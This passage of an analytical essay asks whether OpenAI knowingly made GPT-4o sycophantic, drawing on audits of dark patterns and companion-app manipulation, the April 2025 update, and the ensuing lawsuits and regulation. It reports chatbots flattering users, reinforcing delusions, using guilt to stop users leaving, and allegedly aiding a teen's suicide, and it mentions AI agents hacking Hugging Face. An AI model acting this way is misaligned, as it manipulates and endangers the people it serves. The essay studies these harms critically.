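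Remedies also tend to look easier in hindsight. Someone using a test for flattery must still decide how much is too much, and a model that scores low for flattery on questions about false beliefs may still lavish praise on a bad business plan. The strongest evidence would be a proposal with an estimate of its cost and a manager's reason for refusing it. Refusing because the test was unreliable would suggest a mistake, while refusing because it might block a popular model would suggest that the manager was willing to accept the flattery.

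### What the company did afterwards

The speed of a correction is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence of intent when a company faces public ridicule, because the company then has good reason to act quickly whether or not it foresaw the problem. A correction made before the public notices is more informative. If employees discover that a model flatters a small group of lonely users, and the company fixes this before any reporter notices, even though this reduces daily use somewhat, the company probably did not want the flattery.

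A quick correction can also be incomplete. Outsiders can test the restored model, but they need internal records to find out whether the company knew that the fault remained.

After a first incident, a company can no longer claim not to know how the failure happens. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of making any given update too flattering, and a company that accepts flattery has a 60% chance. One bad update is three times as likely from the second company, and three in a row are 27 times as likely. This assumes that the updates are independent. If all three inherited one undetected fault, they count as a single failure. Flattery may also return through a different cause, such as memory instead of thumbs-up ratings. A repeat is the strongest evidence of a choice when the same signal causes it and the company has added no test for it.

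### Auditing behaviour from outside

Researchers without access to a company's files can still test its products. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested language models for six dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people against their own intentions, often for profit. The six included sycophancy and "user retention", meaning trying to create a sense of friendship with the user. The researchers gave 660 prompts to 14 models from five companies and had three of those models judge all 9,240 answers, including their own.

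The judges found sycophancy in 13% of answers and user retention in 77%. Sycophancy ranged from 1% for Claude 3 Opus to 32% for Mistral 7B, and user retention from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o's rates were 16% for sycophancy and 84% for user retention.

These figures describe answers to prompts that the researchers wrote to provoke the behaviour. In a typical user retention prompt, someone who had had a terrible day and had nobody to talk to asked the chatbot to be a friend. A warm reply could count as a dark pattern. The sycophancy prompts mostly invited the model to endorse conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth. A model could reject those claims and still praise the soggy cereal cafe, so the benchmark might have missed much of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025.

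The judges also varied in how closely they agreed with human annotators. On sycophancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 and GPT-4o scored 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Kran and colleagues' results cannot establish the claim in their abstract that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". GPT-4 showed this bias in 64% of the relevant answers and Mistral 7B in 1%, but GPT-4 may have recommended OpenAI's products because so much of its training text discussed and praised them. Models from the same company also behaved alike. Kran and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values, but shared training data would produce the same resemblance.

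In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, a moment when the user's wishes are unusually clear. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers checked whether each reply used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there.

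| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60. In a second experiment, this line made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy the conversation any more than people who got an ordinary goodbye.

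A company therefore has something to gain from these replies, and may lose few users over them. When 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, the curiosity line scored 43 out of 100, a plain goodbye 46, and a line in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm 74. But this incentive doesn't show that a company chose the replies. Chai had published its efforts to raise retention two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, so the rates do not simply follow companies' stated commercial aims.

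Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let people leave. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that designers' intentions affect how an app behaves. But Flourish is one app, and it differs from most of the others in more than its purpose. Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, and a possessive one may behave as its creator wished. The researchers leave open whether the manipulation came from optimisation, the developers' instructions or fine-tuning, and whether the designers knew how common it was.

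Even precise targeting would not prove intent. Training on user signals could lead a chatbot to use guilt only on people about to cancel a subscription, even if nobody planned it. An outside audit becomes much stronger evidence when the researchers send their results to the company and repeat the test a year later. The company then knows about the behaviour, and outsiders know when it found out.

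### The GPT-4o record

The public record on GPT-4o includes some evidence of each kind, but the evidence about the April release differs from the evidence about the months after OpenAI withdrew that release.

| Evidence | April 2025 release | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | OpenAI added a thumbs signal and did not publish its weight | OpenAI still used user signals and did not publish their weights |
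| Ablations | OpenAI tested changes separately, but not for sycophancy | OpenAI published none |
| Criteria and targets | Users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease | OpenAI promised sycophancy tests, and later aimed for 5% more daily users |
| Warnings | Testers thought the model felt off, and some discussed sycophancy on Slack | OpenAI had itself described the risk in public |
| Cheaper remedies | OpenAI could have kept the old version while it ran a test | OpenAI had a less flattering model, but restored GPT-4o for paying users |
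| Correction | OpenAI acted within days, but went back to a version that also flattered | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Repetition | The March version was already too flattering, but it is unclear who knew | Tests found newer models safer |

### April as an accident

OpenAI has argued that it missed the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, users liked it, and OpenAI's own published rules for the model prohibited flattery. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback, according to Georgetown Law. Willison (2025), an independent developer, compared OpenAI's long account to a good report on a service outage, except that the bug was in the model's personality.

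Even Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the reporters who revealed the testers' concerns, open their investigation by writing that OpenAI "inadvertently" destabilised some users' minds. They also report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had little chance of seeing the worst cases.

A small A/B test could easily show that people returned more often while revealing nothing about a rare harm such as psychosis, which supports this part of the defence. *Turning a big dial* argues that companies like OpenAI can measure the effects of their changes within weeks, and that it seems plausible they can do so precisely even for vulnerable groups. This is true of common behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the daily return rate from 40% to 41%, at the usual level of statistical significance, a company needs about 38,000 users in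 each group. For the same chance of detecting a 5% relative rise in a sign of psychosis that affects 0.07% of users, it would need more than nine million in each group and a reliable way of recognising the sign.

The same essay treats the withdrawal as evidence that OpenAI cared about more than engagement, since it would otherwise have kept the model. This is fair, but the withdrawal is weaker evidence that OpenAI did not knowingly take the risk, because it followed several days of public mockery, which the company would have wanted to stop either way.

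OpenAI's explanation is incomplete too. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* welcomes the company's openness but notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had used other training techniques or changed the system prompt. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If the prompt contributed to the flattery, the thumbs signal may have mattered less than most accounts suggest, though the failure would still be an accident.

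### April as recklessness

Critics of the release need only show that OpenAI took a known risk, not that it wanted flattery. Gretchen Krueger's remark that some harm "was foreseen" supports that charge, although she was talking about training chatbots to keep people coming back and not about this update. Georgetown Law makes the argument about the April update more directly, writing in a heading that OpenAI "proceeded with deployment despite recognized issues".

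The best evidence is the testers' warning and a less-noticed fact reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy when it released the update. Somebody there had evidently judged the risk serious enough to measure. The company released the update before the tests were ready, after the team responsible for the model's tone had raised concerns. None of the published accounts explains why the update could not wait.

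The brief also cites a history of weakening safeguards: the departure of nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of highly capable AI, a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time for safety testing, and OpenAI's removal of "mass manipulation" from its pre-release risk framework on 15 April, nine days before the update began. This history makes a careless release more likely, but it is weaker evidence of recklessness, which requires that the people who approved the release were aware of the risk. The researchers who left worked mostly on other dangers, and a company can cut testing time without anyone thinking about flattery.

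OpenAI has come close to admitting that awareness. It described weighing good test results against the experts' "subjective flags", so whoever made the decision knew that experts had doubts. A manager who had heard only that the tone seemed slightly off may have been negligent, but one who had read the Slack discussion of sycophancy and released the model without a further check was probably reckless.

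### April as a knowing choice

Kran and colleagues call sycophancy a dark pattern, which suggests that it serves the company at the user's expense. They published their benchmark before the April update and made no claim about the update. Victims' support groups and lawyers for people who were harmed go further, according to *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Mint in February 2026. They allege that GPT-4o prioritised engagement over safety, and they compare it to social media.

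On this view, the company ran the A/B test to find a version that brought people back, and the test worked as intended. A person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that training on users' feedback had produced "a 'wow' bump" in daily users.

But an honest team would also have seen and celebrated a large benefit. To show that the April release was a knowing choice, the critics would need evidence that a decision-maker knew the model flattered people and was practically certain that this would hurt some of them. No such evidence is public. The April record fits recklessness better if the testers' specific concern reached the people who approved the release, and negligence if it did not.

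### The months after

OpenAI explained on 2 May 2025 that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which made ignorance a much weaker defence from then on. Anyone who later decided to rely on that feedback knew about the problem, although they may have believed they had solved it.

They had some reason to believe this. GPT-5 flattered less, and OpenAI had promised to test new models for sycophancy. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that the company had not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged an independent check of them. Outside researchers have since run tests that partly make up for this.

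Sam Altman's call in December for "better use of user signals" can therefore be read in two ways. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, takes it to mean that OpenAI was pushing harder for engagement even if its models became more sycophantic, though he inferred the part about sycophancy and did not quote it from the memo. He also reports that Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, whose voters have shown some preference for agreeable answers. Aiming for first place there creates pressure to flatter users, which OpenAI had every reason to recognise.

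Later models offer a partial check on Tangermann's prediction. GPT-5.2 did well in later safety tests, but he expected its release within days of his article, too soon for the memo to have affected most of its training. GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence because it came later, and Transluce found it less likely to reinforce delusions. If OpenAI did use more feedback, it seems to have done so without bringing back the worst behaviour, which counts against a knowing return to flattery.

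The case for a knowing choice is strongest for GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI had a safer replacement and had read reports of users in crisis, yet it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days of withdrawing it and kept it for another six months. According to Mint, people briefed on the decision to retire the model told the Journal that officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. If they had reached that view by the autumn, OpenAI spent months selling access to a model it believed was hard to make safe.

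Managers may also have brought GPT-4o back because they feared that removing it suddenly would hurt people who depended on it. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he cried when he learned that it was going. The choice would still have been a knowing one, but that motive could make it defensible, especially if the company used the extra months to help those people move to another model.

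We can't tell from the number of reported victims how dangerous GPT-4o was compared with other models. The Human Line Project, a support group, has gathered about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for much of this period, so we would expect it to account for most cases even if other models were equally harmful per user.

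On the public evidence, OpenAI knowingly accepted some risk to users when it restored GPT-4o. It is unclear whether OpenAI was practically certain that this would cause serious harm. The evidence about its newer models is more favourable, and is consistent with OpenAI wanting growth while making real efforts to avoid flattery.

### The missing records

Georgetown Law asked in 2025 who had authorised the April release, what internal messages showed the company knew, and how the update had scored on OpenAI's own measures. Some of the answers may now become public. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, in June 2026. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that eight states have sued the company.

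For the April update, the most important record is the material the approvers saw before deciding. If it included the testers' examples of flattery, it would be hard to argue that the failure was an accident. A summary that mentioned only tone would support OpenAI's account. Messages about the March version matter almost as much, because if managers already knew that it flattered users, the April update was a second failure.

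For the later period, investigators would need the dated minutes of the meetings about restoring and retiring GPT-4o, the full December memo, and the changes to the reward that followed it. They should also look for candidate models that OpenAI rejected. Strong evidence that the company meant what it promised in May 2025 would be a version that users loved but OpenAI rejected for failing a sycophancy test, whereas if managers released popular versions despite such failures, that would strongly suggest a knowing choice.

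## How courts and legislators treat intention

Many of the legal claims against OpenAI could succeed without proof that anyone there wanted ChatGPT to flatter people or knew that it would hurt them. Most plaintiffs allege knowledge or purpose anyway, because proving either can increase the damages and is likely to make a jury angrier with the company.

### What each claim requires

Under California's strict product liability, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, from the best-known of these cases, relies on both tests. Because the tests concern the product and not its maker, a company that tested carefully and honestly missed the danger can still lose. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product, although in May 2025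 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design.

Other claims depend more on what the company knew or should have known.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about the defendant's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability) | Nothing |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | The danger was known or knowable at the time |
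| Negligence | Nothing, though what the company knew affects how much care was reasonable |
| Deceptive practices | Usually nothing, but extra penalties often require a "willful" violation |
| Fraud | The company knew its statement was false, or did not care, and meant people to rely on it |
| Punitive damages in California | Malice, oppression or fraud |

Under the consumer protection laws of Florida and Oregon, a violation is "willful" if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. A company can therefore commit a willful violation without knowing this, a standard that resembles negligence.

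Punitive damages come closest to requiring bad intent. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code defines malice as conduct intended to injure the plaintiff, or "despicable conduct" done with "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. Conscious disregard is close to what the Model Penal Code calls recklessness, so a jury can punish a company that never wanted to hurt anyone. But the plaintiff must provide clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that the claim is highly probable. The investigator in the earlier example put the probability of a knowing choice at 73%. That is enough to find against the company on the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", but probably not on this one.

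The section also requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the corporation committed, authorised or ratified the misconduct, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. A plaintiff therefore can't easily win punitive damages by adding up what junior employees knew, as prosecutors did with the Bank of New England. The Slack channel in which OpenAI's testers discussed sycophancy would matter here mainly if somebody senior had read it.

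This gives plaintiffs a reason to name executives. In suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the plaintiffs allege that a team under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the police about the attacker's account. WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

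### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that the company rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate testing, and that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note.

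The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025. *News Alert* (2025), an unsigned summary from their side, described this as a change of theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct."

The main new evidence was two revisions of OpenAI's written rules for its models. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the assistant to refuse several kinds of inappropriate content, including self-harm, with words such as "I can't answer that." On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec, in which it told the assistant to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources where applicable, and "not change or quit the conversation." In the second revision, on 12 February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky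 situations.

People at OpenAI wrote these rules, so they evidently meant the model to keep talking. The dispute is about their reasons and what they expected. The Raines allege that the purpose was engagement. None of the passages they quote mentions engagement, though a company would be unlikely to state that motive publicly. Someone who believed that a flat refusal abandons a person in crisis could have written the same rule. On the other side, Edelson PC cite an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users it is not human and direct them to someone they trust or a crisis line.

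The family's lawyers also overstate how much the rules changed. The 2022 guidelines banned material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which need not include a teenager's statement that he feels hopeless. The lawyers describe this as a ban on any discussion of suicide. After the February revision, the rules still stated that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Ostrovsky (2025) noted this in the TIME article *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, and the amended complaint acknowledges it, but *News Alert* claims that the revision weakened the ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care.

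A revised rule is a different kind of evidence about intention from an over-weighted reward. Someone chose the rule's wording, and OpenAI published it with a date. Engineers who add a thumbs-up signal may not know what the model will learn from it. A model trained to agree with people may also do more damage if its rules forbid it to end a conversation.

Raine died two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing its 25 April update, so the update cannot have affected the answers he received. He may have been using the late-March version by the time he died, which Altman later counted among the updates that made the chatbot too sycophantic. The Raines allege more broadly that OpenAI built sycophancy into GPT-4o from the start.

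According to Ostrovsky, the family's lawyers will now have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them. The Model Penal Code calls this recklessness. The new theory therefore seems to be that OpenAI intentionally changed its rules, not that it intended anyone to die. The seven counts are two of strict liability, two of negligence, and one each of unfair competition, wrongful death and survival (claims that Adam could have brought himself). None requires proof that OpenAI meant to harm Adam. The change of theory matters mainly for punitive damages, which his parents are seeking.

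For those, the evidence about what OpenAI knew may be more important than the rules. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags triggered no intervention. A jury might well find conscious disregard if senior managers knew that such flags led to no action and left the system as it was, but the classifier's scores alone don't establish that any officer knew.

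The complaint also compares GPT-4o's score of 100% on a self-harm test that used single prompts with its score of 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. The family needs to show what the company knew before April 2025, but this statement only shows what it knew by August.

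*News Alert* attributes Adam's increasing use of ChatGPT to the February revision. He went from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The timing fits, but his use could also have risen because his condition was worsening for other reasons.

OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer to the court. It argued that Adam's suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use by using the service without a parent's consent and by getting around its safeguards. These defences concern causation and misuse, so they could help OpenAI even against a strict liability claim, where its intentions are irrelevant. The misuse defence is weaker if a company could foresee that teenagers would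 behave this way.

### The coordinated cases

According to Fortune, seven more suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o knowing it was not ready, despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The suits appear to refer to the original launch in May 2024. Testers raised their concerns about the April 2025 update almost a year later, so those concerns are not evidence of what OpenAI knew at the launch.

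On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered suits from several California counties to be coordinated under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number 5431. There were 12 cases according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) and 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Murphy paused them until a trial judge could take over, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, from lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, says the San Francisco court will handle them together. One judge can now supervise the exchange of evidence for all the cases, which may be how OpenAI's internal records become known. Coordination does not decide whether the allegations are true.

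More suits have followed. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes one that alleges OpenAI quietly removed an instruction to reject users' false premises. This allegation is more closely related to sycophancy than the self-harm rules are. If the plaintiff can prove it, it would be evidence of a choice that did not depend on the reward.

In a separate federal case, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that a parallel suit in state court should block this one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not address what OpenAI knew.

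As of 1 December 2026, the San Francisco litigation was still pending and no verdict in the Raine case had been reported. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families were waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### The states

State attorneys general rely mainly on consumer protection law, so their central question is whether OpenAI misled the public about safety. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes advertisements that present ChatGPT as reliable and OpenAI's assurances to parents, then argues that the product is neither safe nor reliable. It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct".

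The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The fraud count depends most on what the defendants knew. Florida also alleges a purpose, claiming that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users hooked "by any means, regardless of the truth", because more use brings more training data and a higher market value.

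As evidence, Florida cites OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become too agreeable. PPC Land, a marketing news site, calls sycophancy a "designed feature" of the model. The admission is good evidence that the model flattered people, but poor evidence that OpenAI designed it to, because OpenAI was explaining what had gone wrong. In reply to Florida, OpenAI pointed to its safety work and said it was "committed to getting this right", according to Benzinga.

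On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and secondarily of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. The suits share lawyers and large identical passages, so they should not be counted as eight independent sources for the allegation.

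Oregon made the most direct allegation about sycophancy when it sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026. The state claims that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" ChatGPT to hook users, according to a detailed account of the complaint reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026). The alleged features include flattering responses "calculated to tell users exactly what they want to hear", a phrase that Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* also quotes. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said that "OpenAI knows that ChatGPT is harming children", according to the state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026).

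Oregon is asking for at least $2.035 billion, its estimate of the injury from negligence and public nuisance, so most of the money does not depend on proving that anyone deliberately engineered flattery. The state also wants civil penalties for violations it calls "willful", a term that, as noted above, covers what OpenAI should have known.

The complaint reportedly cites Altman's remark that some young people say they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything. He added, "That feels really bad to me". Oregon can use this to show that he knew of the dependence, but his public regret suggests that he didn't plan it, unless the regret is insincere. The company's later conduct may be better evidence of intention. Oregon alleges that it went further into the youth market with a teen version whose safeguards were easy to bypass.

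KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that no specific incident in Oregon led to the suit. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company would keep adding safeguards and that it supported policies for the entire industry "and not just one company". Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents* reports that he did not directly address the claim that OpenAI knowingly endangered children.

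California sued a day before Oregon and also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", but its case concerns AI agents that hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Pusateri said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if California wins, the result will show little about whether OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people.

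### What the social media cases proved

The states have used this approach before. In October 2023 a coalition of them sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had "knowingly designed" harmful features on Instagram and its other platforms to addict children (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rosenblum, Bipartisan AG Coalition Sue Meta*, 2023). Individual users and other states also brought cases, and two of these reached juries first.

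In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, and another $3 million in punitive damages after finding malice, oppression or fraud. Meta disputed both verdicts.

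The Los Angeles verdict is the closest precedent for the Raine case because it applied section 3294 to a product that people found hard to stop using. The plaintiff's lawyers relied heavily on internal research, employees' messages to each other, and targets for time spent on the platforms. Jurors did not have to decide that Meta wanted to harm children, because conscious disregard was enough, so the verdict doesn't show which of the two they found.

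In the states' federal case, the judge mostly denied both sides' requests for a ruling without trial and scheduled an advisory jury for August 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. The states had not yet proved their claims, but there was a real dispute to try. Meta settled that month. Oregon's settlement is worth $125 million. It caps children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, shuts them out at night and silences notifications while they are at school, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026).

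The settlement changed the product, but it did not establish that Meta designed its features to addict children. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would expose embarrassing documents, or because the terms cost less than years of litigation. The Los Angeles verdict is better evidence of intent, but it supports only a claim of conscious disregard or something worse.

Lawyers suing OpenAI may find it harder to obtain similar proof of intention, because nobody at OpenAI had to write or approve a flattering answer in the way that a team at Meta had to design and approve features such as notifications. The lawyers would have to rely on records of OpenAI's training and release decisions, which remain mostly private.

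### Rules about effects and rules about aims

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by regulating what a product does. The European Union's AI Act does this only in part. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

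The words "or the effect" mean that regulators need not prove that a company set out to distort anyone's behaviour, and under the Act's recitals they need not prove that it intended the harm. But manipulative techniques must still be "purposefully" manipulative, so a company could argue that a model which learned flattery from thumbs-up ratings did not use it on purpose. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 partly address this argument by discussing systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. Even so, a regulator would have to show that ordinary flattery impaired users' decisions and was likely to do significant harm. That would be much easier to prove for a chatbot that encouraged someone's delusions than for one that praised a user's business idea.

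Most of California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies regardless of intention. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

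A court can check whether a reminder appeared without searching anyone's email for evidence of intent. Such rules are easy to enforce, but they cover only what legislators thought of. A chatbot that flatters someone for three hours and then suggests a break can still comply with the reminder rule. An early version of the bill would have addressed engagement more directly by requiring operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards, which slot machines also use, but legislators removed that requirement. The duty to minors also depends on what the operator knows about a user's age, which gives companies some reason not to find out.

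China has considered regulating providers' design goals. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. It would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The proposed ban addresses what critics accuse OpenAI of, but a provider could comply on paper by writing down a different goal. Regulators would then have to infer the real goal from the provider's rewards and targets, with the same difficulties as the investigator in the previous section.

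In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The Commission can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If it later brings a deception case, it will not have to prove intent, because the usual test is whether a claim would mislead a reasonable consumer. But a company that has described its tests to the Commission will find it harder to say that it never considered the risk.

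### The case for an objective standard

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should rely less on intention. Under many laws, liability depends on what the person who caused the harm intended or knew. For instance, an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot doesn't know or intend anything in the human sense, so a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with software. Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people and companies behind the software to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or treating them as if they had intended the foreseeable results.

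Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

An objective standard, such as reasonable care, would suit the case of Larkspur, the invented company whose monthly user tests made its chatbot steadily more flattering although nobody chose flattery. A court might find that nobody at Larkspur had a guilty mind, but under this standard it could still ask whether the company should have tested for flattery.

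Under a formula Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a test for flattery would cost Larkspur $300,000, including the delay. Without the test, there is a 10% chance of releasing a version that does $20 million of harm. The test would catch such a version half the time, preventing an expected $1 million of harm, so skipping it would be negligent whatever the managers wanted. If the test caught only one bad version in ten, it would prevent an expected $200,000 of harm, and skipping it would be reasonable.

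A company may be at fault for not testing for flattery even if its competitors did not test for it either. Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932, in a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but he held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI would have a weaker defence than the tug owners, because Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, more than two years before the April 2025 release.

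An objective standard also weakens a perverse incentive. Internal research helped defeat Meta in court, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to study their users. A company that is liable for what it should have known gains less from ignorance. Some of the incentive would remain, because punitive damages would still depend on what senior people actually knew.

Critics can fairly object that Ayres and Balkin's argument fits the reward problem imperfectly. Their argument concerns software that has no intentions, but people design rewards and approve releases, and courts can ask what those people knew. An objective standard also treats a careful team that misjudged a new risk the same as a manager who read the warnings and ignored them. Most people think the manager deserves worse, and a law that ignored the difference would lose a way of deterring deliberate harm.

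An objective standard also doesn't make causation easier to prove. A jury in the Raine case would still have to decide whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently, and suicide usually has several causes. The standard could also make companies too cautious. A company that is liable for any bad outcome might find it safest to refuse every conversation about despair, which could deny help to people like Brandon Estrella, who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt. A negligence standard handles this better than strict liability without a test of benefits, because a court can consider the people a conversation helps as well as those it harms.

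The strongest objection, about deliberate harm, applies mainly to using an objective standard for punishment. A family that has lost a son needs compensation whether the company was cynical or careless, and it usually cannot see the records that would show which. California already largely separates compensation from punishment. The Raines can seek compensation by proving a defective design, and they need evidence of conscious disregard only for punitive damages.
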